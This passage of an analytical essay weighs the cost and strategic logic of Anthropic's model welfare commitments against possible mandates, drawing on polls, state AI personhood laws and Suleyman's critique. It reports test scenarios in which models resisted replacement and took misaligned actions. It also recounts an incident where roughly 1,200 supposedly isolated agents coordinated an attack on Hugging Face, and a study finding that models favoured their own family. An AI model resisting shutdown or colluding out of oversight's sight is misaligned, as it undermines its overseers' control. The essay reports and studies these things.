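Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft translated the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and took its risk thresholds from California law. He promised to revise the section on state laws and noted that some members of Congress would not pass a bill without limits on state regulation.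 Mowshowitz replied that the proposed limits on blocking a model looked like a decision to put business interests first.

In his December post, as 凤凰网 reports it, Amodei concedes that the section on state laws was too broad and says he had not read the text. He defends the role of the courts by arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax, while one that has to justify its decisions tends to be more rigorous. It is plausible that this would improve regulation, but requiring an agency to justify its decisions would also protect Anthropic from hostile officials.

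Amodei now promises to support mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to develop better AI. He says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. These measures go beyond the transparency rules that Anthropic already met when it first supported them, and waiting periods would hold back its own research. Backing them when a bill is close to passing would be better evidence of the company's motives than supporting rules that match its current practice. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, so supporting them may put little burden on the company for now.

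### Competition from open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what a company can gain by raising its rivals' costs. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models without buying access. If a law does not reach these developers, perhaps because they are small or foreign, their costs stay the same. In the first example, a rule that covered only half of the fringe's output would raise the price by $2 instead of $4. If it covered none, the leader would bear the cost of the rule and the price would not rise.

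A closed developer could therefore use the law against open-weight models only if the law covered them. A developer can monitor the users of a model it runs on its own computers and can shut that model down, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. A requirement that developers be able to shut down every copy of a model might be easy for a closed developer to meet but make open release impossible.

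Even if a closed developer supported such a requirement, its motive would be unclear, because the inability to recall a dangerous model is also a real safety concern. Its position on weaker open-weight models would be better evidence. If its concern is safety, it should be willing to exempt models that pose little danger, including those that compete with its cheaper products.

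## What model welfare commitments consist of and cost

Nearly all the public model welfare commitments so far come from Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private. It still decides which models run, how to retrain them and whether to delete them, so it has more to promise than a developer that publishes its weights. That developer can be fairly sure that copies will survive, but gives up control over how people treat them.

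### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* describes the programme as overlapping with the company's work on alignment, safeguards and the character of its Claude models.

On 15 August 2025, Anthropic gave two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a chat with a persistently abusive user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), this is a last resort, used only after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed. The user can start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic has since retired both models, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude can still end chats in the main app and in Claude Code, the company's programming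 tool.

The ability now also serves to enforce a rule. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, addresses abusive behaviour toward the company's models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the rule covers only sustained and needless cruelty. It exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction, and model testing and research. According to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026), the policy does not explicitly mention banning users.

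In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expresses about the development of later ones, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the preferences included a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic provided both.

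Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, from February, says that paying subscribers can still use the model. The company also gave the model a newsletter because its interview answers expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Staff review its weekly essays and post them unedited. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

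The company also publishes welfare assessments in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The one for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, tracked signs of positive and negative emotion, self-image and internal conflict across thousands of test conversations, according to the law firm Akerman. Researchers also interviewed three running copies of the model. The assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, takes up pages 144 to 182 of its system card, according to a summary called *Section 5*. Huxiu's *Anthropic新版使用守则禁止虐待Claude，引发大模型意识与道德地位争议* (2026) reports that an outside psychiatrist spent 20 hours talking with Claude, and that the company consulted a Catholic priest and a rabbi.

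*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have. The company published the document on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient but considers the question open enough to call for caution. This passage doesn't commit the company to any particular action, but it has drawn more criticism than the promises that do.

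### What other developers have said

Other developers have mostly just acknowledged the question of model welfare. Akerman reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, disclosed an internal discussion channel on AI welfare. Zaremba said it was conceivable that some kinds of training could cause immense suffering, but "frankly, we don't understand it." Google DeepMind has advertised for researchers to study machine consciousness, among other topics, but neither this nor Zaremba's disclosure is a commitment to a model.

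Mowshowitz said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the November 2025 promises went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. In a later post, *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, he wrote that only Anthropic took the problem seriously enough to try to address it.

A company may keep an old model available for reasons other than the model's welfare. OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025 but reversed the decision within days because customers who had grown attached to the model protested. It retired the model in February 2026.

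Microsoft opposes model welfare commitments. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, argued in a September 2026 essay that companies should not treat models as though they had feelings, preferences or rights.

### The direct cost

Anthropic describes both letting models end chats and preserving their weights as low-cost, but gives no figures. Rough estimates support this description. The table's inputs are invented, except for the numbers of models, which come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. In early December 2026, that page listed 38 models, 20 of them retired, including eight since January. Some of the listed models may share weights, and the page leaves out models that only staff use.

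| Commitment | Assumptions | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ending abusive chats | 1 in 10,000 of 10 million subscribers cancels a $20-a-month plan over it | $0.24 million |
| Keeping weights | 38 models × 4 terabytes × 3 copies, at $25 per terabyte per month | $0.14 million |
| Retirement interviews and reports | 8 models × 2 staff × 1 month, at $50,000 per person per month | $0.8 million |
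| Welfare assessments | 12 new models × 10 staff × 2 months, at the same rate | $12 million |
| Access to Opus 3 | 64 AI chips reserved all year at $3 an hour each | $1.7 million |
| Total | | About $15 million |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The estimated total cost of the commitments is 0.02% of that annual revenue. If the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be 0.2%. The constitution's passages on moral status add almost nothing to the cost, because Anthropic would train its models on a similar document anyway.

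Staff time is most of the total cost, and it grows with the number of models the company releases and retires. Storage costs grow with the number and size of models but not with how many people use them. The cost of ending chats depends on use, but each ended chat saves computing. Anthropic has published no figures on how often chats are ended, according to Goa. A reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke the model into ending a chat, but it kept responding (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). Ending a chat by mistake would matter more in Claude Code, where it might interrupt paid work.

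Continued access is the most expensive promise per model. To answer requests promptly, a company has to keep a model's weights loaded on AI chips. Many users share that expense when a model is popular, but an old model may leave the chips mostly idle. On the table's assumptions, storing a model costs $3,600 a year, while keeping it available at a minimal scale costs $1.7 million, over 450 times as much. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post about weight preservation suggested restarting old models occasionally. Another expected the computing for this to be negligible, although setting up the software again might not be.

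### Demands that reach the business

Campaigners, or anyone who took the models' own answers at face value, could ask for much more than this. Opus 4.6's interviews included requests for some form of memory, the ability to refuse interactions in its own interest, and a voice in decisions, as well as concern about changes to its values during training. Akerman presents the ability to stop a task as Anthropic's response to one of these requests, but the company had introduced it about six months before the interviews appeared.

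The next table prices some of these larger demands, again with invented inputs and Anthropic's revenue.

| Demand | Assumptions | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every retired model available | The other 19 retired models, each at the same minimal scale as Opus 3 | $32 million |
| Let models refuse paid work | They refuse 1% of it | Up to $670 million in lost revenue |
| Pay models for their work | 10% of revenue goes into a fund for their benefit | $6.7 billion |
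| Never end a conversation for good | 100 million new conversations a day, each given one cent of computing every day from then on | A rate of $133 billion by the end of the first year |

Mowshowitz reports an operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. At that margin, the company earns about $7.4 billion a year before interest and taxes. The fund in the third row would cost nearly all of that.

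Anthropic's existing promises mostly require action once per model, and the company has a few dozen models. A right to refuse, to be paid or to keep running would cost much more because it would apply to each conversation or each hour of computing, which is what the company sells. Chips that run a model for its own benefit cannot serve customers at the same time.

The first row is awkward because Anthropic can easily afford $32 million. The estimate may be too low, because newer models may need more chips and some retired models would attract many users. Or the obstacle may be a shortage of chips and engineers more than money. *Model deprecations* says that the company retires models to make room for new ones and hopes to make past models available again.

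The last row depends on what the moral patient is, if there is one. Anthropic's preservation policy protects weights, but when interviewed, each instance of Opus 4.6 identified more with itself than with Claude as a whole. If the instance is the moral patient, keeping the weights may protect the wrong thing, and the number of possible moral patients grows with every new chat. Saving the transcripts would be cheap. At 50 kilobytes each, a year's worth would take up about 1,800 terabytes and cost about $550,000 a year to store. But many users would want to delete their conversations, so saving them could put models' interests in conflict with users' privacy.

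The cost of limits on training is harder to estimate because they would affect how a developer makes its product. Training changes what a model tends to do, and developers often want to change tendencies that the model expresses as preferences. When Anthropic's tests showed models resisting replacement, the company said that part of the solution was to train them to relate to such circumstances more positively. A rule against training models contrary to their preferences could forbid that training.

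Limits on stress tests would conflict with safety work. Anthropic learned about this resistance by placing models in fictional scenarios where they faced shutdown and replacement. If models can suffer, such tests may make them suffer, but without the tests a developer would know less about what its models might do to people. The cruelty rule avoids this conflict by exempting testing and research, which lets the developer treat models in ways it forbids to users.

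A mandatory pause would cost revenue too. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over the three months to September, or about 13% a month. If a pause in training set that growth back by one month, the company would lose roughly $0.7 billion in the first month and more later. This estimate assumes that growth depends on new models. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports that assumption, since the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development.

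Anthropic has chosen its commitments partly because they cost little. It says it will consider low-cost responses to models' preferences, and that acting on those preferences is worthwhile at least when the cost is low. The small total in the first table therefore partly reflects this selection, and it is a poor guide to what protecting models would cost if they turned out to have serious interests.

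### Suleyman's objection

Model welfare commitments may carry risks that outweigh their financial costs. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argued that Anthropic's approach could make AI impossible to control. He argues that training Claude on its constitution, which Anthropic wrote mainly for Claude to read, teaches it that it may be conscious and may be a moral patient. Claude then repeats these ideas persuasively in the first person, and its developers and users take them as signs of an inner life. Suleyman expects a model trained this way to act as though it were entitled to freedoms and protections, which would make it harder to contain.

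He also thinks that consciousness probably requires a living body, because it seems to have evolved to help organisms stay alive. If so, the commitments would bring no moral benefit to offset the risk. He states flatly that AI systems are not conscious, but he also acknowledges that the science is not settled.

His point about circular evidence is strong. If a company trains a model to express uncertainty about its moral status, the model's uncertainty shows that the training worked. Anthropic itself calls retirement interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, since the context can bias the answers. Its assessments also draw on other evidence. In Opus 4.6, for example, researchers found internal patterns associated with panic and frustration when the model kept writing an answer that its own reasoning had rejected. But training shapes those patterns too. A model's denials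 that it has experiences would be no better as evidence if it had been trained to make them.

The step from uncertainty to loss of control has less support. Suleyman's main illustration is an incident in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents built a shared message board and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people were violating their rights. The incident shows how dangerous coordinated agents can be, but these agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing in his account suggests that they had such a belief.

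*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study put five models from different developers into seven settings with other AI agents and measured how often each model behaved as though the others' welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often. It was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress and to include protections, such as a way to leave, in experiments it designed on other models. It also showed more regard for copies from its own family than for other models.

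These results give Suleyman's worry some basis, because a model that protects other models might also help misaligned ones. Cassel and colleagues raise this risk, but note that regard for other models could also encourage useful cooperation. They say it is unclear whether such regard played any part in the Hugging Face attack. Their study does not isolate the effect of Anthropic's constitution. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came second, so a model can apparently acquire this tendency without a welfare programme like Anthropic's.

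Suleyman has commercial interests on more than one side. Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, but he said in June that Microsoft wanted to stop paying Anthropic for its models (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). These interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's published reasons for its commitments imply that they would instead make models easier to control. In some of its tests, models facing replacement took misaligned actions when they had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means and took misaligned actions only when the scenario offered no other option. Telling a model that the company will keep its weights and record its objections may therefore make it less likely to resist.

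Those tests took place before Anthropic published its current constitution, so that document did not cause the resistance. Earlier training might have, since the company has had a constitution of some kind since 2023. The tests also don't show that promises reduce resistance. Researchers could test both possibilities by running the same replacement scenarios with and without the promise, and by comparing models trained with and without the passages on moral status. Until such experiments give a clear answer, the commitments' largest indirect effect could be either harmful or beneficial.

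The company also gives reasons unrelated to regulation or moral status. Researchers can learn from old models by comparing them with new ones, which requires keeping the weights. Some users value a particular model even when its successors are more capable, and access to Opus 3 is a feature for paying subscribers. If it attracts or keeps enough of them to cover its cost, it would make commercial sense without any political benefit. Preserving weights would also make commercial sense if the company ever wants to sell access to an old model again.

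### Customers and critics

Akerman warns of a different cost, for businesses that use AI. If regulators or the public decided that models were moral patients, a company might have to audit every use of AI, abandon some of them and write off investments. The firm compares this with the EU's data protection law, which forced companies to change their practices whatever their managers thought of privacy. It advises businesses to review their suppliers' welfare disclosures and to settle in their contracts who pays if new rules make a model unusable.

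Such clauses would make a welfare commitment a cost of selling the model, because customers might ask for compensation or prefer a supplier that has never raised model welfare. This risk would be greatest for repetitive work, which businesses often give to AI. Opus 4.6's system card reports that the model sometimes avoided highly repetitive tasks, though Anthropic thought this unlikely to be a major welfare issue.

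The warning is speculative, and it comes from a firm whose business is advising companies on legal risk. Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly several months after it published the Opus 4.6 assessment, which is evidence that it has not lost many customers so far. A rule protecting models would also affect customers of developers that had made no welfare commitments. A supplier's disclosures do, however, create a written record that a customer knew of the question, and Akerman advises companies to document how they dealt with it.

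Commitments also attract criticism from people who want stronger ones. Mowshowitz notes that people who care about model welfare often get angry with Anthropic, the company that does the most about it, and he harshly criticized its treatment of Claude Opus 4.7 himself. In response to the cruelty rule, The Irish Times' *Anthropic wants us to be kind to our chatbots. This raises questions* (2026) asked whether conscious models would make an AI company "a kind of benevolent slave owner". A company that calls its models ordinary software is less exposed to that question.

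### Freedom to change course

A promise to keep weights indefinitely restricts what a company can do later. The company might want to delete a model that turns out to be unusually dangerous if stolen, or a court might order it to destroy one trained on unlawfully obtained data. The company must also protect every preserved model from theft. Still, a company can reverse preservation but not deletion, which Anthropic gives as a reason for the policy.

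Anthropic could withdraw most of its other commitments without breaking its word. It calls them exploratory, does not promise to act on models' preferences in every case, and at first promised Opus 3's newsletter for only three months. AI developers have already weakened safety pledges more prominent than these.

But breaking a promise to models could harm a company in a way that breaking an ordinary pledge does not, because later models may learn about it from their training data. Anthropic says that a model's trust in the company can affect its interview answers, and that the company wants to build high-trust relationships with its models. If Anthropic's safety argument is right, models that had learned to doubt its promises would have more reason to resist replacement. The company would then lose the safety benefit even if no customer or legislator cared about the broken promise.

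## Whether model welfare commitments would forestall stronger demands

A developer that adopts model welfare commitments to preempt a mandate is betting on how people outside the company will react. The argument that the bet would pay has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Present commitments cost little.
2. A costly mandate or campaign on behalf of AI models is a real prospect.
3. Commitments make it less likely.
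4. They do not invite larger claims.
5. Developers therefore have a strategic reason to adopt them.

No author appears to have defended the whole argument in print. A few writers have argued for the second premise, and the models of preemption give a general reason to believe the third. Most writers who discuss the fourth reject it.

### How small a change in the odds would pay

A commitment is strategically cheap if

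C + F < Δp × L + B

C is the commitment's direct cost per year. Δp is the amount by which the commitment lowers the probability that a mandate or campaign will be in force in a given year, and it is negative if the commitment makes the mandate more likely. L is what that mandate or campaign would cost the developer in a year. F is the expected yearly cost of other demands that the commitment invites, such as pressure to do the same for more models, and it excludes the mandate or campaign itself to avoid counting the same harm twice. B is the yearly value of every other benefit, such as safer models or easier hiring.

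Suppose a commitment costs $10 million a year and has no side effects, and a mandate would cost the developer $5 billion a year, about three quarters of what Anthropic would lose if it had to put a tenth of its revenue into a fund for its models. The commitment is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the mandate by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it raises the probability by 0.2 points, the developer's expected loss is $20 million a year, half in direct costs and half in added risk. No survey could detect a change this small, so a developer could be wrong for years about whether the commitment raises or lowers the probability.

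The size of the threat limits what a commitment can save.

| Probability of the mandate without the commitment | Expected loss per year | Share of the threat the commitment must remove to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | Cannot pay for itself |
| 0.2% | $10 million | All of it |
| 1% | $50 million | 20% |
| 5% | $250 million | 4% |
| 20% | $1 billion | 1% |

If the mandate could not take effect for ten years but the developer paid for the commitment from the start, a 10% discount rate would raise the necessary fall from 0.2 to about 0.5 points. The developer might then do better to wait until the threat was closer, unless early promises are more persuasive than late ones.

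The first premise holds for what Anthropic has promised so far. Its commitments cost about $15 million a year, so to break even they would need to lower the probability of a $5 billion mandate by 0.3 percentage points. The other three premises are harder to establish.

### Public opinion

Few Americans think that AI systems are already sentient. In a nationally representative survey of 1,099 adults from late 2024, 17% believed that sentient AI existed, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), the 2023 survey in the same series found that one in five believed it and that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Belief in sentient AI did not grow between the two surveys, although Akerman's *When Science Fiction Becomes Enterprise Risk* describes the minorities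 who hold these views as growing. Models have improved a great deal since late 2024, so opinion may have changed.

Support for AI rights usually depends on the AI being sentient, and even then it is limited. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 how people should treat an AI system if they were confident it had experiences. Both groups were divided over whether anyone should protect its welfare for its own sake. Support for protecting such systems was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses. Civil and political rights, such as voting, were among the least popular ideas.

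The same survey suggests that most people expect the question to become pressing only later. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had experiences was 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The median respondent wanted to be 67% confident before giving an AI any moral consideration, which is higher than even the 2100 estimate. Respondents who gave dates instead of probabilities expected AI experiences sooner, with medians of 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, but they could not answer "never".

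Public support for safeguards may overstate support for welfare commitments. Among the public, 85% agreed that developers should begin implementing safeguards now, as did 68% of the researchers, but the question did not say who the safeguards would protect. Many of those who agreed may have wanted protection for humans, since 59% of the public thought that AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them.

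If people came to believe that models were sentient, they might demand that companies stop building them. Pauketat and colleagues found that 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. That figure excludes people with no opinion, and the wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, only 31% of the public supported a government ban and 41% opposed one. Still, a ban would cost a developer far more than a rule about kind treatment. Better treatment of existing models would not satisfy people who think nobody should have made them.

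For now the public worries mainly about AI's risks to people. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

### Laws about AI's status

American legislators have addressed legal status for AI mostly to deny it. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states that prohibit AI personhood.

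| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | AI cannot be a legal person | Laws passed in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines | Became law in April 2026 |
| Ohio | AI is nonsentient and cannot be a person | In a House committee as of April 2026 |
| Missouri | AI is nonsentient | Bills failed |
| Kentucky | AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

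Tennessee's law passed by 93 votes to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Its Republican sponsors gave reasons that had little to do with model welfare, citing chatbots running for office, robots running companies, and deaths linked to AI companions (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). The idea appeals to both parties, as the Kentucky proposal comes from a Democrat (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

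Ohio's bill goes further and would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, and would hold users liable, according to Strohacker (2025) in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the clause that declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state." The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page showed the bill still in committee in April, and it will lapse with the legislature's term at the end of December unless both chambers pass it.

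A state that denies AI legal personhood can still mandate model welfare protections. Animals are not legal persons, yet every American state punishes cruelty to them. Tennessee could likewise forbid developers to mistreat their models. Ohio's clause would be a bigger obstacle because it declares AI incapable of suffering, so a law to prevent that suffering would make little sense. But a later legislature could repeal the clause.

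No legislature appears to be seriously considering a mandate to protect models for their own sake. By contrast, states saw nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Developers try to shape a mandate when they take it seriously. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write the chatbot rules so that they exempt some of their main products.

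A threat could also come from business law or the courts. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a form of company that an AI agent could run by itself, which would in practice give the agent some of a corporation's rights. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some political recognition of AI personhood eventually, because law develops by analogy and companies already have rights. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) finds that most legal systems could give AI legal personality but none is required to, and argues that all should refrain for now. AI might gain the right to own property or sign contracts without any right to decent treatment, as corporations have. Akerman is more definite that advocates, employees, shareholders, clients and regulators will apply pressure over welfare, but it does not estimate when a law might come or how likely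 one is.

### Whether supporters are blockaded

In the deterrence model, people whose political costs are high enough will not seek a mandate even if firms do nothing. Supporters of an AI welfare mandate appear to be in that position. They would have to persuade the public that a model might suffer, agree on what would help it, and pay for the campaign, while gaining nothing for themselves. By contrast, the American consumers in Stigler's example could have saved $25 each by defeating the oil quota.

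AI rights do have supporters. Suleyman, who opposes such rights, cites an AI Rights Institute and a July 2026 article in The Guardian by the philosopher William MacAskill and the social scientist Lucius Caviola as part of a "growing chorus". But the opposing groups are better organised. The Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, published a Pro-Human AI Declaration that calls for a ban on AI personhood, according to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026). The Ohio House of Representatives lists the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, among the witnesses in favour of the Ohio bill. Even *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay in favour of legal rights for AI, says such rights would probably be very unpopular at first.

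If supporters are blockaded, the model predicts that developers will volunteer nothing. Most of the industry has made no model welfare commitments, but Anthropic has, and its commitments would then need another explanation.

One possible reply is that Anthropic expects a fall in the organising costs that keep supporters out of politics, and wants to act first. Such costs can fall suddenly, as they did when the Toxics Release Inventory showed Americans which factories were polluting. But Anthropic's disclosures are the nearest thing AI has to that inventory. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model gave itself a 15% to 20% probability of being conscious, and includes a transcript in which the model, unable to stop giving a wrong answer, writes that a demon has possessed it. These disclosures are very useful to campaigners, and a company that wanted supporters to stay out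 of politics would have withheld them.

Another difficulty is that, in the theoretical model, restraint deters no one if the firm can reverse it, and Anthropic could end most of its protections for AI models by changing its policy. But it cannot take back its published statements that an AI model may be a moral patient, because others can keep quoting them. The protections, which might reassure people, are therefore easier to reverse than the statements, which might alarm them.

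Campaigns aimed at a company rather than a legislature are a more realistic threat, as OpenAI found when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o. Akerman cites research from Syracuse University in which 27% of posts showed a clear emotional attachment to the model. But most of the protesters were defending something they used, and OpenAI eventually retired the model even though users cancelled subscriptions. Keeping an old model available, as Anthropic has done with Claude Opus 3, could prevent such a protest even if everyone agreed that the model felt nothing.

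### Reassurance and alarm

A commitment could reduce demand for a mandate among people who already care about models, but it could also make more people care. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the public comes to take model welfare seriously and, if it does, a 20% chance of a mandate, for an overall probability of 2%. Suppose also that a commitment lowers the 20% to 15% by showing that developers are dealing with the problem, but makes the public more likely to take model welfare seriously. The following results use the earlier costs of $10 million a year for the commitment and $5 billion for the mandate.

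| Chance that the public takes model welfare seriously after the commitment | Overall probability of a mandate | Developer's net gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $15 million |
| 12% | 1.8% | Nothing |
| 13.3% | 2% | −$10 million |
| 15% | 2.25% | −$22.5 million |

With these invented numbers, the commitment stops benefiting the firm once it makes public concern a fifth more likely. The example illustrates why drawing attention to the issue matters so much when concern is rare. Few people first learn that pollution is bad from an environmental pledge, but a pledge to protect a chatbot may be the first hint many people get that a chatbot could need protection.

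Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger. A researcher could show Anthropic's commitments to one group and nothing to another, then ask both groups whether they want a law and whether models might matter morally. Experiments on other industries are a poor guide because, in the most favourable ones, voluntary standards weakened support for a law most when every firm took part. Anthropic is nearly alone, and Microsoft has refused to follow. In December, EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported that Suleyman would oppose comparable measures while he held his post. He was speaking on the Forward Future podcast, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

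Welfare commitments might reduce demand for regulation in general if they made a company seem more trustworthy. *The Sentience Readiness Index* cites a finding that people who trust AI companies tend to oppose regulating AI, while people who trust the government favour it. But the finding is a correlation, and trust in the industry is low. Public Citizen cites an August 2023 poll in which 82% of American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

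Several critics think that commitments invite larger claims. Hoel and Aguirre list the growing commitment to AI welfare among the pressures that will increase demands for AI rights, and argue that almost any right could start a slippery slope that ends with humans losing power. Suleyman fears that models will come to act as though they had rights. A writer in The Irish Times raised the question of slavery after Anthropic had forbidden only cruelty. A reader commenting on *The stakes of AI moral status* argues that anyone who wants to protect a being with moral status will eventually have to deal with legal personhood.

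The history of animal law gives some reason to doubt that limited protections lead to stronger ones. American states have punished cruelty to animals since the nineteenth century without granting any animal personhood. Sebo (2025), in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future*, recounts how New York's highest court declined to hear a case about two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, and later ruled against an elephant named Happy. Sebo writes that many people resisted these claims because they feared a slippery slope. That fear may be part of what keeps societies from extending stronger protections.

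The analogy with animals has limits. Developers have trained AI models to describe their own moral status as uncertain, and these descriptions reach millions of people each day, which has no parallel among animals. Protecting animals also did not threaten the existence of every business that used them, partly because cruelty laws usually exempted farming. A similar exemption for ordinary commercial use would make an AI welfare mandate cost much less than $5 billion, reducing a developer's gain from preventing it.

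Opponents may react to welfare commitments more strongly than supporters do. If the commitments provoke laws like the one proposed in Ohio, they could make a costly welfare mandate less likely, though hardly in the way the preemption models describe. The trend towards such laws began before Anthropic announced its welfare programme in April 2025. Idaho acted in 2022, and Tennessee's bill dates from February 2025. The Ohio and Kentucky proposals came later and could be partly a reaction, but their liability provisions suggest another concern, that people will blame an AI for their own crimes.

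Whether stronger demands arise may eventually depend more on evidence about consciousness than on any company's promises. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that even Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious. A commitment to keep a model's weights would be unlikely to satisfy the public if such evidence appeared. Without it, the commitment may not have prevented anything, since stronger demands might never have arisen anyway.

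### Satisfying the advocates

Models cannot campaign for themselves, so a developer only has to satisfy the people who might campaign for them. An advocate can easily see and appreciate a newsletter by a retired model. It is much harder to know whether the newsletter benefits the model, or whether the millions of conversations that end each day harm anyone.

Unlike animals and future generations, AI models can make requests when interviewed, and advocates can quote them. But the developer's training shapes those requests, which gives the industry more control over the testimony of those it might be harming than any industry has had before. If a model requests only things that are inexpensive to provide, the reason may be that its interests are modest or that it was trained to request little.

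Some advocates want things that kind treatment does not provide. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving advanced AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property, in order to protect humans. In their game-theoretic model, people and a capable AI with conflicting goals each have reason to attack first, and they argue that enforceable rights would make peaceful trade more attractive to both. A developer could preserve every model it ever made without granting such rights. Granting them would mean letting models keep some of what they earn, which is among the most expensive concessions a developer could make.

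These proposals compete with one another. *Consider granting AIs freedom* separates the case for legal rights from the case for AI welfare, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* tries to balance rights against human control. Disagreement among advocates makes it harder for them to organise, which protects developers for now. It also means that a concession to one group may leave the others as dissatisfied as before.

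### Whether a mandate would hurt competitors more

A developer that already protects its models might gain from a law that forced competitors to do the same. It would gain only if the law raised the price it could charge by more than it raised its average cost, which would depend on what the law required.

| Duty | Developer that keeps its weights private | Developer that publishes its weights |
|---|---|---|
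| Preserve retired models | Pays a little for storage | Pays almost nothing, since others may hold copies |
| Assess each model's welfare before release | Pays mostly for staff time | Pays the same, which is harder for a small developer |
| Prevent users from abusing models | Can monitor users and close accounts | Cannot control downloaded copies |
| Pay models, or let them refuse work | Loses revenue as use grows | Loses little when others run the model |

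Only the duty to prevent abuse would clearly favour a closed developer. If the law made developers responsible for how every copy of their models was treated, nobody could publish weights without legal risk. Anthropic already bans sustained cruelty to its models, so complying would add little to its costs. But a duty to pay models or let them refuse work would burden Anthropic more than a competitor that gives its weights away, and an advocate powerful enough to win the duty to prevent abuse might go on to demand this one too.

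An AI developer trying to raise its rivals' costs would have to ask for a law, as Arco did in California, but no developer appears to have sought a welfare mandate. Anthropic has drafted an entire federal bill and could have proposed welfare duties, but its public legislative proposals concern transparency, testing and audits.

### Other explanations

Developers may have other reasons to make these commitments, and the reasons lead to different predictions.

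| Explanation | What a developer would do |
|---|---|
| Strategic preemption | Promise more as a mandate becomes likelier, and avoid drawing attention to possible suffering |
| Sincere concern | Spend more as the evidence that models matter grows stronger, even when nobody is watching |
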